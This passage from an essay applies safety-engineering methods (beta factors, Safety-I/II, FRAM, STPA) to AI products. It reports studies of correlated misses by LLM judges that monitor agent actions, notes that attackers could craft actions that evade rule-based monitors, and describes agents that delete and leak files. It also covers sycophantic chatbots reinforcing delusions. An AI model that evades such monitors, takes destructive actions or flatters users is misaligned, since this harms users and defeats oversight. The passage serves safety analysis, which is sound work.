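of those requests. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats both. Perhaps the training data for both left out the same unusual way of phrasing a request. Reliability engineers call this fraction the *beta factor*, written β. If *p* is the failure rate of each safeguard, then

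P(both fail) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

The first term covers failures with a shared cause, and the second covers failures that coincide by chance. With *p* = 1/1,000 and β = 1/10, the first term is 1/10,000 and the second is less than one in a million. The pair fails about once in 10,000 dangerous requests, roughly a hundred times the rate given by simple multiplication. Over ten million such requests, that means about 1,000 dangerous answers instead of ten.

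In the fault tree, the shared cause becomes an event that can cause the top event by itself. It is a cut set of one, so the system does have a single point of failure.

Developers can also use the formula to decide where to focus their effort. A third safeguard with the same blind spot would hardly help, because it would reduce only the cases where the safeguards fail together by chance, which are already rare. Making both safeguards ten times as reliable would make the pair ten times as reliable, not a hundred times. Cutting the shared fraction of failures from a tenth to a hundredth would help almost as much, without improving either safeguard.

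A beta factor of a tenth is lower than field data suggest for some safety equipment. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations. It recommended beta factors of 11% to 20% for the valves, detectors and sensors studied, where an earlier industry handbook had used 5% to 7%. Manufacturers could at least test those devices against a specification.

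For AI safeguards the fraction can be much higher. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that check what an AI agent is about to do. They included language models acting as judges and a list of fixed rules that looked for patterns in the text. The test set contained 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. If they had failed independently, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but this happened in 5.2%. So when one judge missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time.

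Pairing a judge with the rule list worked much better than pairing two judges. The list alone missed 13.4%, slightly more than the judges did, but together with one judge it missed only 1.3%, very close to the 1.4% predicted by multiplying their miss rates. A list of rules doesn't learn from text, and it apparently misses different actions than the judges do. Yang could not establish how much of the overlap between the judges' misses came from similar models and how much from actions that were hard to judge. For the operator of a safeguard, the dangerous action gets through either way. Nobody in the test adapted their attacks to the safeguards, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

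Agents are most likely to fail together when they run on the same model. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap, but choosing one from another company didn't reduce it further, so an operator can't assume that buying from two suppliers gives two independent safeguards.

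Shared errors may become more common as models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, even after allowing for a shared developer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters.

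Taking a vote among models doesn't solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models making the same mistake often outvoted those with the right answer.

These experiments cover judges, agents and exam questions, not a chatbot paired with its own output filter. Their results still make independence a poor default assumption for a model and a filter that learned from similar data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes the complaint that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Yang's method measures a layer's value by running all the safeguards on the same cases and counting what the new one catches that the others miss.

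### Patching AI products

AI developers find and fix failures much as software teams do. Red-teaming uses people or other models to provoke bad behaviour before the public does. Developers then patch what they find, often by retraining the model on better answers or adding a rule to a filter. They can keep each failed case as a regression test and rerun it before every release in case the fault returns. After release, users and staff report incidents.

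Pan and colleagues recommend that AI companies do this more formally, with a system in which every reported failure leads to an analysis, a correction and a check that the correction worked. They count retraining as a repair, but unlike replacing a valve in a plant, it can change parts of the model's behavior that have nothing to do with the fault. Earlier test results may then no longer apply, so Pan and colleagues want developers to record every change and retest whatever it might affect.

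Finding and fixing faults works best when engineers can reproduce a fault and locate it, as with the misrouting bug in Anthropic's servers or a filter that crashes under heavy load. Sycophancy became better suited to this approach once OpenAI had a test for it, because engineers could then at least detect it before a launch.

One fix to Yang's rule list kept working, but a set of others did not extend far beyond the cases that prompted them. The project team wrote 630 test cases, and whenever one exposed a missing rule, they added the rule and kept the case. The patched rules missed 6.1% of the dangerous actions in those cases, but 52.9% in a separate set about cloud accounts, databases and similar systems. The comparison is a little unfair, since the standard rules were not written for that area. But agents in use will also meet situations that no tester thought of, and a low miss rate on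 familiar cases is a poor guide to how well the rules will work there.

An additional pack of rules for cloud systems did generalize to the separate set. It was written without consulting that set, yet it caught 17 more of the set's 87 dangerous actions. All four AI judges had already caught those 17, so testing only the rule list would have shown progress even though the safeguards as a whole had not improved.

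A problem in trained behaviour can also return after its original cause is gone. OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins after the personality that had encouraged it was gone. A regression test limited to that personality would have missed the problem in GPT-5.5, but counting mentions of goblins across all answers would have caught it. Developers therefore have to test for the behaviour itself, and not only under the conditions where they first saw it.

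Removing a cause and adding a barrier can work well together. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered dangerous material out of a model's training data, then used circuit breaking to make the model stop when it starts to produce harmful content. The combination resisted some attacks better than filtering alone, especially prompts that included examples of the unwanted answers, although it made little difference on some other tests. The two safeguards act at different stages, so they may have different weaknesses, but only a joint test can confirm this.

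### Whether anyone practises Safety-I

Leveson thinks that Hollnagel attacks a straw man in his 2014 book, which describes Safety-I in much the same terms as the white paper. She writes that in 40 years of safety engineering she has not come across an industry that works this way, though a few of the least sophisticated organisations might. She complains that Hollnagel attributes foolish beliefs to engineers, such as that they can find and eliminate the cause of every accident, and rarely cites anyone who holds them. Engineers talk about "unknown unknowns" because they know that they can't foresee everything.

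She is persuasive about timing. Hollnagel calls Safety-I reactive, but that description does not fit the System Safety programme for missiles. The white paper is somewhat more careful, since it includes risks that people identify in advance, but it still treats prevention as a response to something already recognised as a problem.

Leveson overstates her case when she says that the bimodality principle "doesn't exist and never did in engineering". Fault trees are standard engineering tools, and NASA's handbook calls a binary outcome, success or failure, "intrinsic" to them. Her distinction between reliability and safety is a better objection, because a fault tree that covers only the failures of individual parts could miss accidents in which every part met its specification.

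In a table comparing the accounts, Leveson also concedes that safety engineers today explain accidents by linear chains of failure events and investigate to find the root cause, which is close to the causality credo. Hollnagel and colleagues weaken their own case by listing STAMP, Leveson's theory of accidents, as another example of the credo, although she rejects root causes and single chains of events.

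Safety-I is a poor description of aerospace engineers, who plan ahead and don't expect perfection. It is more accurate about how many investigators explain accidents, and it is also a good description of how developers patch AI products. A team that collects bad outputs, trains against them and watches the number of reports fall is doing roughly what Hollnagel describes.

### Safe models and safe systems

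*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of AI safety research. (AUC is a common score for how well a model separates two classes.) The paper argues that most of the field works on components, by aligning models, running benchmarks, red-teaming for known faults and adding filters, and then treats good results as evidence that a product is safe. It says the properties of a model are "necessary for responsible design, but they do not on their own establish safety".

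One example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem had already performed well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody had explained to the pilots, and fatal crashes followed. Another example is a model that American healthcare providers used to find patients who needed extra care. It used the cost of past care as a measure of how ill people were. Black patients had spent less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, and would have done so even if it had predicted costs perfectly.

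Kroll and colleagues add that treating a large language model as a single component does not make the system simple. The model takes over work that many separate programs and people used to do, and their interactions still exist even though the diagram no longer shows them. They also criticise the Swiss cheese model for assuming that failures are random. The results on AI judges support this criticism, at least when the Swiss cheese model is used to justify multiplying failure rates.

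A defender of alignment and benchmarks can reply that a system containing a bad model will rarely be safe, whatever surrounds it. Kroll and colleagues accept this when they call the component properties necessary. People still disagree about how to decide which properties to test. McDermid and Jia (2020) offer a good method in *Safety of Artificial Intelligence*. They start with hazards of the whole system, derive requirements for the model from those hazards, and use the test results as evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place.

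McDermid and Jia tried this on a model that recommends treatment for sepsis. It had learned from hospital records how much of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, to give at each step. Large sudden changes in the dose can cause dangerously high or low blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. They found that the model recommended such changes for 35% of patients, compared with 2.6% under the doctors who had treated them. They named sudden dose changes as a hazard, wrote a safety requirement against them, and went back to develop a safer version of the model.

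This example shows Safety-I at its best. Anyone with the records could reproduce the fault, and a numerical threshold with a medical rationale separated acceptable from unacceptable changes. A score on a general medical benchmark would not have been connected to a patient in this way. But the requirement covers only one hazard, which McDermid and Jia chose as an illustration. A model that always raised doses gently but a little too late would meet the requirement, and no single recommendation would look like a failure.

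## Safety as succeeding under varying conditions

A sepsis model that raises doses slightly too late might do little harm, because a nurse who saw a patient getting worse would probably call a doctor first. No incident report would record the correction. Hollnagel and colleagues think that safety depends largely on corrections like this one, and that managers overlook them because nothing goes wrong. They proposed Safety-II, the view that safety is the ability to succeed under varying conditions, to give such corrections due attention.

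### Why work usually goes right

If an activity fails once in 10,000 times, it succeeds the other 9,999 times. Regulators demand a detailed report on the failure, and hardly anyone studies the successes. The white paper puts the failure rate in hospitals much higher, from a few per cent up to 10% of inpatients. Success is still far more common than failure there, and Safety-I does not explain why.

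The white paper's explanation starts from the premise that nobody can fully specify working conditions in advance. A guideline on headaches may run to fifty pages, and an emergency department that followed all of it for every patient would have almost no time left for treatment. Some public health systems have more than 2,000 policies technically in force. Machines can run unattended if somebody has completely specified their surroundings, but conditions in a hospital are never completely specified.

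People therefore adjust their work. Hollnagel and colleagues call the job as managers and procedures describe it *work-as-imagined*, and the job as people actually do it *work-as-done*. The gap isn't necessarily misconduct. For example, *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* mentions health workers who give up or redefine some goals and shed some of the demand on them to keep care safe.

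The most contested premise is that the same adjustments produce both success and failure. Leveson says she cannot tell what this could mean, since forgetting to turn off a tap floods a kitchen and doesn't cause a flat tyre. But her own paper describes a case that fits the premise. A nurse did not give a patient a certain drug before surgery. She had never given it in similar cases, and leaving it out had caused no problems. This operation was new to the hospital and did require the drug, but nobody had told her, and everyone involved thought someone else was giving it, so her usual practice harmed the patient.

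If this premise is right, managers who ban the adjustments will prevent successes as well as failures. They should find out how ordinary work gets done, choose what to study by how often it happens rather than how badly it ends, and give people the time and information to adjust well. Hollnagel and colleagues offer this approach as a complement to finding and fixing faults.

Chatbots fit the first premise even better than hospitals do, because users can type anything and no developer can list all the conditions. They also fit the third premise, because the same warm, agreeable manner may comfort a lonely user and encourage a deluded one.

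### Four abilities and functional resonance

Resilience engineering, the field behind Safety-II, developed in the 2000s. Hollnagel, David Woods and Nancy Leveson edited one of its early books, published in 2006, although Leveson has since become one of Safety-II's harshest critics. Hollnagel later proposed that successful work depends on the abilities to anticipate, monitor, respond and learn (Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues, 2025, *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well*).

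Waymo's trouble in the San Francisco power cut shows that a system can have some of these abilities and lack others. Its cars could respond to a dark traffic signal, and the company learned from the outage and changed its software. But it apparently did not anticipate how many confirmation requests a citywide outage would produce. Better monitoring of the backlog would have helped only if staff could also act on it, for example by letting the cars proceed without confirmation.

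To study how ordinary adjustments combine, Hollnagel developed the *functional resonance analysis method*, or FRAM. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft discharge letters, a doctor checks each draft, and a pharmacist dispenses the drugs it lists. An analyst would work through four steps:

1. Describe the functions that the work needs. Here they are drafting, checking and dispensing.
2. Describe how each function normally varies. The model writes longer letters for complicated patients, the doctor reads faster when the ward is full, and the pharmacist asks fewer questions when a letter looks thorough.
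3. Work out how the variations could reinforce one another. In a bad winter the ward fills with complicated patients, so the longest letters arrive when the doctor has the least time, and they look thorough to the pharmacist.
4. Find ways to monitor this build-up, and to dampen it or encourage variations that help. The model could list every changed dose at the top of the letter, for instance.

*Resonance* is when ordinary variations reinforce one another, in this case until the doctor misses an old dose. A fault tree could include "the doctor misses the error" as an event, but the analyst might well treat it as independent of the letter's length. FRAM requires the analyst to ask why checking is quicker on some days than on others.

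The method still depends on what the analyst notices. Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, cites a healthcare study in which 39 of the 40 sources of variation identified using FRAM were things staff did. An analysis of an AI product that focused so heavily on staff could easily miss variation in the model.

### Testing a task under changed conditions

If conditions always vary, passing a test once is weak evidence of safety. A developer who accepted this would repeat the same task under different conditions, for example by rephrasing the instruction, moving an object or disabling a tool. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability (2026)* asks whether an agent degrades gracefully or fails abruptly when conditions depart from normal, and whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail. Safety-II is less strict about the output than the usual definition of robustness, because an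 agent whose usual route is blocked may do something quite different and still succeed.

*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System (2026)* tested ten methods of controlling simulated household robots with language models, on 400 tasks such as finding and carrying objects. The researchers disturbed the surroundings and the instructions, and measured how much extra work each robot needed to get back on course. In simplified form,

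recovery cost = (1/*W*) × Σ (*t*/*t*₀) × *g*

where the sum runs over every step from the disruption until the robot is back on course. *W* is the normal amount of work still to do when the disruption happened, *t* is the time a step took, *t*₀ is the time such a step normally takes, and *g* measures how far the robot's planning, movement and risk exceeded their normal levels. Dividing by *W* means that the cost is relative to the work that remained.

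They also increased the disturbance on a scale from 0 to 1 and recorded *stress capacity*, the highest level at which performance stayed acceptable. The table shows four of the ten methods.

| Method | Tasks completed | Recovery cost | Stress capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.66 |
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.85 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.21 |
| ReAct | 38.5% | 6.5 | 0.50 |

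Reflexion and CoPAL completed almost the same share of tasks, but Reflexion's recovery cost was 4.8 times as high. A buyer who saw only the success rates would think the two were equivalent. ReAct had the lowest recovery cost of all ten methods but completed far fewer tasks than CoPAL, so recovery cost can't replace the success rate either.

Improving one kind of resilience could also weaken another. One change helped robots cope with severe disturbance but raised their recovery cost from 36.7 to 99.6. The rankings may not carry over to real kitchens, because these are simulations and a language model supplied some of the scores. Still, the comparison between Reflexion and CoPAL is a good reason to record how an agent succeeded as well as whether it did.

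Developers would also need to study how users and operators compensate for the model's errors, because a more accurate model can make the product less safe if users catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose an assistant gets 2% of its answers wrong and users catch 90% of the mistakes, so two mistakes per 1,000 answers get through. A new version gets only 1% wrong, but users trust it more and catch only half of its mistakes, so five per 1,000 answers get through.

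A benchmark of the model alone would miss this. *Human Resilience in the AI Era (2025)* notes that current studies mainly measure task performance and reliance, and calls for direct measures of resilience. An operator could measure it directly by planting known mistakes where they cannot hurt anyone, counting how many of the mistakes users correct, and repeating the test after each new version of the model.

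### Incident response for AI agents

Most safeguards for AI agents try to stop a bad action before it happens. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system, Agent Incident Response, that deals with what happens afterwards. It works from rules that developers write in ordinary language. Each rule specifies the tool whose use activates it, the incident to look for, and how to put things right.

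In one example, a household robot pours a mug of coffee onto a switched-on television. This triggers a rule about liquids and electrical appliances. The robot checks the state of the room, concludes that an incident has occurred, turns off the television and cleans up the coffee. It then abandons its original task and writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on a coding agent, a simulated household robot and an agent that uses a web browser, all running on GPT-5. They gave the agents tasks that could easily lead to harm and judged the results by hand. The agents caused 567 incidents in the coding tasks, 143 in the household tasks and 47 in the browser tasks. In all three settings, AIR detected more than 90% of the incidents, fixed more than 90% of those that could be fixed, and produced an effective rule against a repeat more than 90% of the time.

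The researchers treated recovery as inapplicable for 18 of the 25 kinds of coding incident, including deleting sensitive files and posting them online, because the damage was irreversible. These 18 kinds made up about four fifths of the coding incidents. AIR could still learn from them, but an operator has to prevent irreversible harm beforehand, however good the recovery system is.

The learning seems to have worked well on repeated tasks. Over three runs of the same 100 coding tasks, the number of incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to none. The agent needed only nine new rules, so each rule must have covered several tasks. But because the later runs included no new tasks, the experiment does not show how the rules would do against an unfamiliar kind of harm.

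AIR raised no false alarms on 85 harmless tasks, although the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 tasks. The checks made harmless tasks take about 40% longer.

Of Hollnagel's four abilities, AIR gives an agent some capacity to monitor, respond and learn. People did most of the anticipating when they wrote the original rules from published lists of the dangers in each test. AIR also falls short of Safety-II's standard in one respect, because it makes the room safe by ending the original task, which leaves the job unfinished. Stopping is probably the right choice after coffee has gone into a television, but it would be a poor one for an agent halfway through adjusting a patient's medication.

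### Whether a model can do the adapting

Hollnagel and colleagues regard people as the source of a system's flexibility. AIR suggests that a model can supply some of that flexibility, though less well without human guidance. When Xiao and colleagues removed the written recovery instructions and let the agent work out its own remedy, the household robot's success rate fell from 92% to 81% and the browser agent's from 98% to 77%. Recovery also took longer. GPT-5 wrote fairly good rules when asked, but some were too narrow or too vague, and others called for impossible remedies such as restoring a deleted file.

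AIR also relies on the agent that caused an incident to recognise it. If the agent pours the coffee because it has mistaken the television for a plant pot, the same mistake may stop it from noticing the problem. In his slides *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) considers this the central danger of automated agents. He takes the idea from Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1950 about "literal-minded" machines. Such a machine can't tell whether its model of the world matches the real one, so it may act correctly for a situation that doesn't exist, as the rental cars did when they disabled themselves on ferries.

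Woods argues that more capable agents make the danger worse, because people delegate more authority to them and their mistakes then have larger consequences. He supports this with Rayo and colleagues' re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. In some, one automated system masked another's misbehaviour. In others, one system compensated for another's misbehaviour until the aircraft reached an unusual state that was even harder for the crew to recover from. Crews were central to resolving the problems, often by changing which automated systems performed which tasks.

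This is good evidence that automatic adaptation can interfere with human adaptation. It is weaker evidence that people adapt better than machines, since something had gone wrong in all 18 cases. Hollnagel's criticism of studying only failures applies here too, because flights on which the automation corrected a problem without incident would not be included.

Woods would keep automation but wants developers to test people and agents together, by interrupting their work and checking whether they can coordinate and then resume it. He also wants displays that show what agents will do next, and spare capacity that a system can use before it becomes overloaded. Testing Waymo's confirmation checks this way, with thousands of requests arriving at once, might well have exposed the backlog before the power cut did.

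According to Leveson, operators can correct a hazardous state only if the system gives them the information to recognise it early enough to prevent the loss. She applies the same conditions to software. By this standard, whether a person or a model should adapt depends on which of them can recognise the hazard and act in time. A pilot may be able to do both, but Thongbue Wongbandue did not recognise the hazard because he believed that the woman he was going to visit was real. The chatbot had his messages, including the plan to meet. A rule in the style of AIR could have required it to correct the belief whenever a user planned to visit a persona, but Meta would have had to regard such a visit as an incident.

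### Defining what goes right

Leveson's main objection to Safety-II is that nobody has defined "goes right". A chemical plant can meet its daily production quota (something going right) while polluting its surroundings with toxic chemicals (something going wrong), and production and pollution can rise together. Hollnagel has written that it is more important for things to go right than for them not to go wrong, which for this plant would mean that meeting the quota matters more than preventing pollution.

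Hollnagel (2021) maintains in *Safety not Enough* that "something cannot go well and fail at the same time". This is true of a single outcome judged by a single standard, but the plant has several goals and can meet one while failing another. The white paper offers a better reply. It counts only outcomes that are both intended and acceptable as success, so a plant that poisons its neighbours is not succeeding, whatever it produces.

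That reply saves the definition by making it depend mostly on what counts as "acceptable". Before anyone can count successes, someone has to say which outcomes are unacceptable. For safety purposes that means listing losses, and Safety-II offers no method for doing so.

Leveson also argues that most major accidents result from the overconfidence that success brings. Operators used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before it massively overdosed a patient. The overdose happened partly because the way they used the machine had changed. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, proposed that people looking for efficiency gradually move towards the boundary of safe behaviour, and usually discover where it is only by crossing it. Someone who skips a step and sees no harm concludes that skipping it is safe. Similarly, a programmer who stops reading an AI agent's code,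 and whose software keeps working, concludes that it is safe not to read the code.

Deep-sea fishing may be an example of this drift. Cooper cites research on captains who decide alone whether to fish, and who keep fishing in increasingly marginal weather. He reports that fatal accident rates halve where formal safety structures are in place. He calls the captains' behaviour pure resilience engineering, which is unfair because nobody was studying their everyday work or helping them adapt. But the example does suggest that freedom to adapt is not enough to make people safe.

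Defenders answer that critics have misread Safety-II as a study of successes. *What Safety-II Isn't* calls this perhaps the most common misconception and says that Safety-II covers routine work and excellent performance as well as near misses, accidents and disasters. *Debrief it all*, which presents a tool for discussing simulated medical cases, likewise describes Safety-II as the study of all events, including mundane ones. The white paper also tells managers to "remain sensitive to the possibility of failure".

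This correction is fair, and it partly answers the worry about drift. Someone who watched people work during a long quiet period could notice the skipped steps before anyone got hurt, while an organisation that waited for incident reports could not. But somebody would still have to analyse the hazard, or test the system under harder conditions than it has met so far, to find out whether the skipped steps mattered.

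### The evidence that Safety-II works

Cooper reviewed Safety-II and two related movements and concluded that their main claims were untested. He found no peer-reviewed evidence on whether any of them reduced incidents or injuries, and he found that they had few methods of their own apart from FRAM. Cooper works for a firm, BSMS, and recommends a rival approach that focuses on workers' behaviour, so he has a stake in the debate. Even so, in 2020 the burden of proof clearly lay with Safety-II's advocates.

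He also warns that high success rates can hide a great deal of harm. If 99.9% of America's 125 million workers survived a year, 125,000 would die, far more than the 5,333 who died in 2019. A chatbot that succeeds 9,999 times in 10,000 can likewise do a great deal of harm because people use it so much. This is an objection to treating a high success rate as proof of safety, but it does not count against studying how the successes come about.

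The evidence has grown only a little since then. Birkeli and colleagues searched eight databases up to February 2023 for tools that help health workers learn from work that goes well. They found 22 articles covering 16 tools, and 17 of the articles reported empirical research. One tool, Learning from Excellence, invites staff to report a colleague's good work so others can learn from it. Staff generally welcomed the tools, but most studies looked at insight into everyday work or staff wellbeing, and few measured patient outcomes.

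Two of those few had encouraging results. A children's intensive care unit that used excellence reports to praise good prescribing cut its use of antimicrobial drugs by 6.5%. In an acute medical unit where staff met to discuss why particular cases had gone well, the rate of cardiac arrests fell by more than half. But the research designs were mostly descriptive, so other changes on the wards could have caused the improvements. The review also left out FRAM, which others had already reviewed. Cooper's claim that nobody has published any evidence is now too strong, but Safety-II remains unproven as a way to prevent harm, and the studies in the review were about hospital staff, not AI.

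### When users approve of the harm

Sycophancy is the hardest case for Safety-II because harmful conversations can be counted as successes. Suppose an operator counts a conversation as going right when the user rates it highly. Flattery could leave 1,000 users in every 10,000 worse off, and the operator might still record 9,999 successes. In OpenAI's tests, people liked the version of GPT-4o that the company later had to roll back for sycophancy.

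An operator who applied Safety-II using this measure could make matters worse. The last step of FRAM includes encouraging variation that leads to wanted outcomes. If the wanted outcome is high ratings, the analyst will find that flattering answers produce them and recommend more flattery.

Counting failures has a similar weakness. Leveson describes schemes that rewarded groups for having the fewest accidents and incidents. Staff hid minor incidents, so fewer were reported, but nobody learned from them and serious accidents increased. Sycophancy can go unreported without anyone hiding it, because most users don't know they have lost something.

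Safety-II does direct attention to the conversations where mild flattery is most likely to turn up. Hollnagel and colleagues point out that frequent small incidents can easily cost more in total than one large accident, and they want people to study what happens often. A reviewer who followed this advice would read a random sample of ordinary, highly rated conversations, whereas one who read only complaints would rarely see the flattery.

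The reviewer would still need a standard other than the user's approval. For advice about quarrels, an operator could ask a sample of users a few weeks later whether they had made up with the other person, and compare their answers with those of users who had talked to a less flattering version. That would take longer than collecting ratings, and the operator would first have to decide that a lasting quarrel counts as a loss.

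## Safety as controlling the hazards that lead to unacceptable losses

Leveson defines safety as freedom from unacceptable losses, so the first step in Safety-III is for the system's stakeholders to decide what counts as a loss. Engineers then look for the hazards that can lead to each loss and eliminate or control them.

Leveson says that safety engineers have long worked towards the same goal, although some fields and countries prefer to set an acceptable risk for a specific loss. Safety-III differs mainly in its theory of accidents and in how little it relies on numbers. She writes that a probabilistic definition of risk "is not emphasized".

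She ranks the ways of dealing with a hazard, using hospital tubing as an example. Ideally, a hospital buys incompatible connectors, so nobody can attach a feeding tube to an oxygen line. If those cost too much, rules and checks can make wrong connections rarer. The last resort is to notice a wrong connection and reverse it before it does serious harm. With a companion chatbot, a company could refuse to offer personas that pass for real people, train the model to correct users who think a persona is real, or alert someone when a user sets out to meet one.

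### Accidents in which nothing failed

In Leveson's theory of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), accidents result from inadequate control. A *controller* is a person, program or organisation that keeps a process within limits. It acts on the process, gets feedback from it, and chooses its next action using a *process model*, its current picture of the state of the process.

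*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses these terms to explain the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the craft landed. The legs vibrated as they unfolded, which made the touchdown sensors send a signal while the craft was still in the air. The software's process model then showed the craft on the ground, so the software turned off the engines 40 metres up.

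Engineers expected the sensors to produce such false signals, but nobody had mentioned them in the software's requirements. Leveson and Thomas think this may be because the software wasn't supposed to be running yet. Its programmers had started it early to spread the load on the processor. The sensors, the software and the engines all met their specifications.

Poor feedback can also explain why parts break. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals didn't break in real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it stops. The simulator didn't reproduce the dip, so pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. The university could have bought stronger pedals or retrained the pilots, but Leveson and Thomas think the best solution was to fix the software.

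STAMP still covers ordinary failures, since a burst pipe is one way to lose control of a gas. It also counts laws, insurance and workplace culture as controls. This breadth helps investigators, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because after almost any accident somebody can think of a control that would have prevented it.

### Perrow's normal accidents

Charles Perrow developed a gloomier explanation after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarises his theory to argue against it.

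Perrow thought that two properties make a system prone to accidents. *Interactive complexity* means the system's parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't see or quickly understand. *Tight coupling* means a change in one part rapidly affects many others. In a system with both properties, small failures combine and spread before anyone can work out what is happening. Perrow held that such accidents are inevitable, or "normal", and that people shouldn't build these systems if an accident would be extremely serious.

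He didn't expect engineers to solve the problem, because he thought safety devices add complexity. In 1966, a piece of zirconium fitted as an extra safety feature inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and the core partly melted.

Dulac and colleagues accept that backups can backfire, but object that backups are the only remedy Perrow considered. Engineers can also replace dangerous materials, simplify a design or loosen the links between its parts. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Engineers also don't have to foresee every accident, since a ship needs lifeboats whatever causes it to sink.

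This is a good reply where designers are free to simplify. Waymo, for example, could have loosened the coupling between its cars, which all depended on the same staff during the San Francisco power cut. But nobody knows how to simplify the inside of a large language model while keeping what makes it useful, so a developer can only limit what the model is connected to and what it may do. Dulac and colleagues concede that companies choose complex, tightly coupled designs because they often do more and run more efficiently. Perrow may therefore be right about many of the systems companies build, even if safer designs exist.

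His theory also covers less than Leveson's. He concentrated on failures that combine, whereas the lander crashed without any.

### A hazard analysis of a chatbot

STPA, the hazard analysis method based on STAMP, has four steps. A general-purpose chatbot is a good test case because some people turn to one when they are in distress. According to Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Dangers of AI in Mental Health Care* (2025), nearly half of the people who could benefit from therapy can't get it, and therapy chatbots can give dangerous responses. OECD's *AI Chatbots in Mental Health Counseling Pose Ethical and Safety Risks* (2026), an entry in an incident database, summarises a study led by Brown University in which models such as GPT, Claude and Llama mishandled crises and reinforced harmful beliefs.

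In the first step, the analyst defines the purpose of the analysis. The stakeholders might name four losses:

- L1: A user dies or is injured.
- L2: A user loses relationships or becomes less able to cope.
- L3: Other people learn what a user said in confidence.
- L4: A user with nowhere else to turn loses a source of support.

Without L4, the company could do well on the others by refusing to talk to anyone who sounds unhappy.

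The analyst then looks for hazards, which have to be states of the whole system that its designers can influence. "A user is suicidal" doesn't qualify, because the designers can't prevent it. "The filter fails" is a possible cause of a hazard, and including it would steer the analyst towards broken parts. Leveson and Thomas also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since the list is supposed to define what unsafe means. For the chatbot, the hazards could be:

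- H1: The product keeps talking to a user in acute danger without directing them to human help (L1).
- H2: The product strengthens a user's delusion or wish to die (L1, L2).
- H3: The product displaces the people a user relies on (L2).
- H4: The product reveals a user's disclosures to others (L3).
- H5: The product turns a distressed user away without offering an alternative (L4).

Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint. Inverting H1, for example, gives the constraint that the product must direct a user in acute danger to human help. A second kind of constraint covers what must happen if a hazard occurs anyway. If the product has strengthened a user's delusion, somebody must find out and step in before the user comes to harm.

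The second step is to model who controls what. The table lists the levels of authority from highest to lowest, with the conversation at the bottom.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Rules, orders, fines | Company reports, complaints, lawsuits |
| Company executives | Targets, budgets, launch decisions | Usage figures, summaries from the product team |
| Product team | Training, standing instructions, filters | Test results, ratings, user reports |
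| Model | Replies, crisis information, ending a role play | The user's messages, notes from earlier chats |

Leveson and Thomas say that just drawing such a structure can make flaws "painfully obvious". Here, none of the controllers routinely learns what happens to a user after the conversation ends. Ratings show whether users liked a reply, but not how it affected them later, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

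In the third step, the analyst looks for *unsafe control actions*. There are only four types, according to a USENIX article by Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss of Google: a controller can fail to act when it needs to, act wrongly, act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop too soon or too late.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The model gives no crisis information when a user describes a plan to die | H1 |
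| Missing | The regulator requires no reports of serious harm when millions of people use the product | H1, H2 |
| Wrong | The model agrees with a user who has a delusion that their family is plotting against them | H2, H3 |
| Wrong | Executives set a target for daily return visits when nobody is measuring dependence | H3 |
| Wrong time | The product team releases an update before testing it in long conversations | H1, H2 |
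| Stopped too soon | The model stops suggesting human help after a user in danger brushes off the first suggestion | H1 |

Each entry includes the context, because agreeing with a user is usually harmless. People take half of the actions, so a benchmark of the model couldn't detect them.

The fourth step is to work out how these actions, or a safe action that has no effect, could lead to a loss. Beginners may get stuck here, and Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal process that also helps reviewers find gaps. Falzone and Treynor Sloss sort the scenarios into four groups: the controller behaves wrongly, its feedback is wrong or missing, its action never arrives, or the process responds wrongly.

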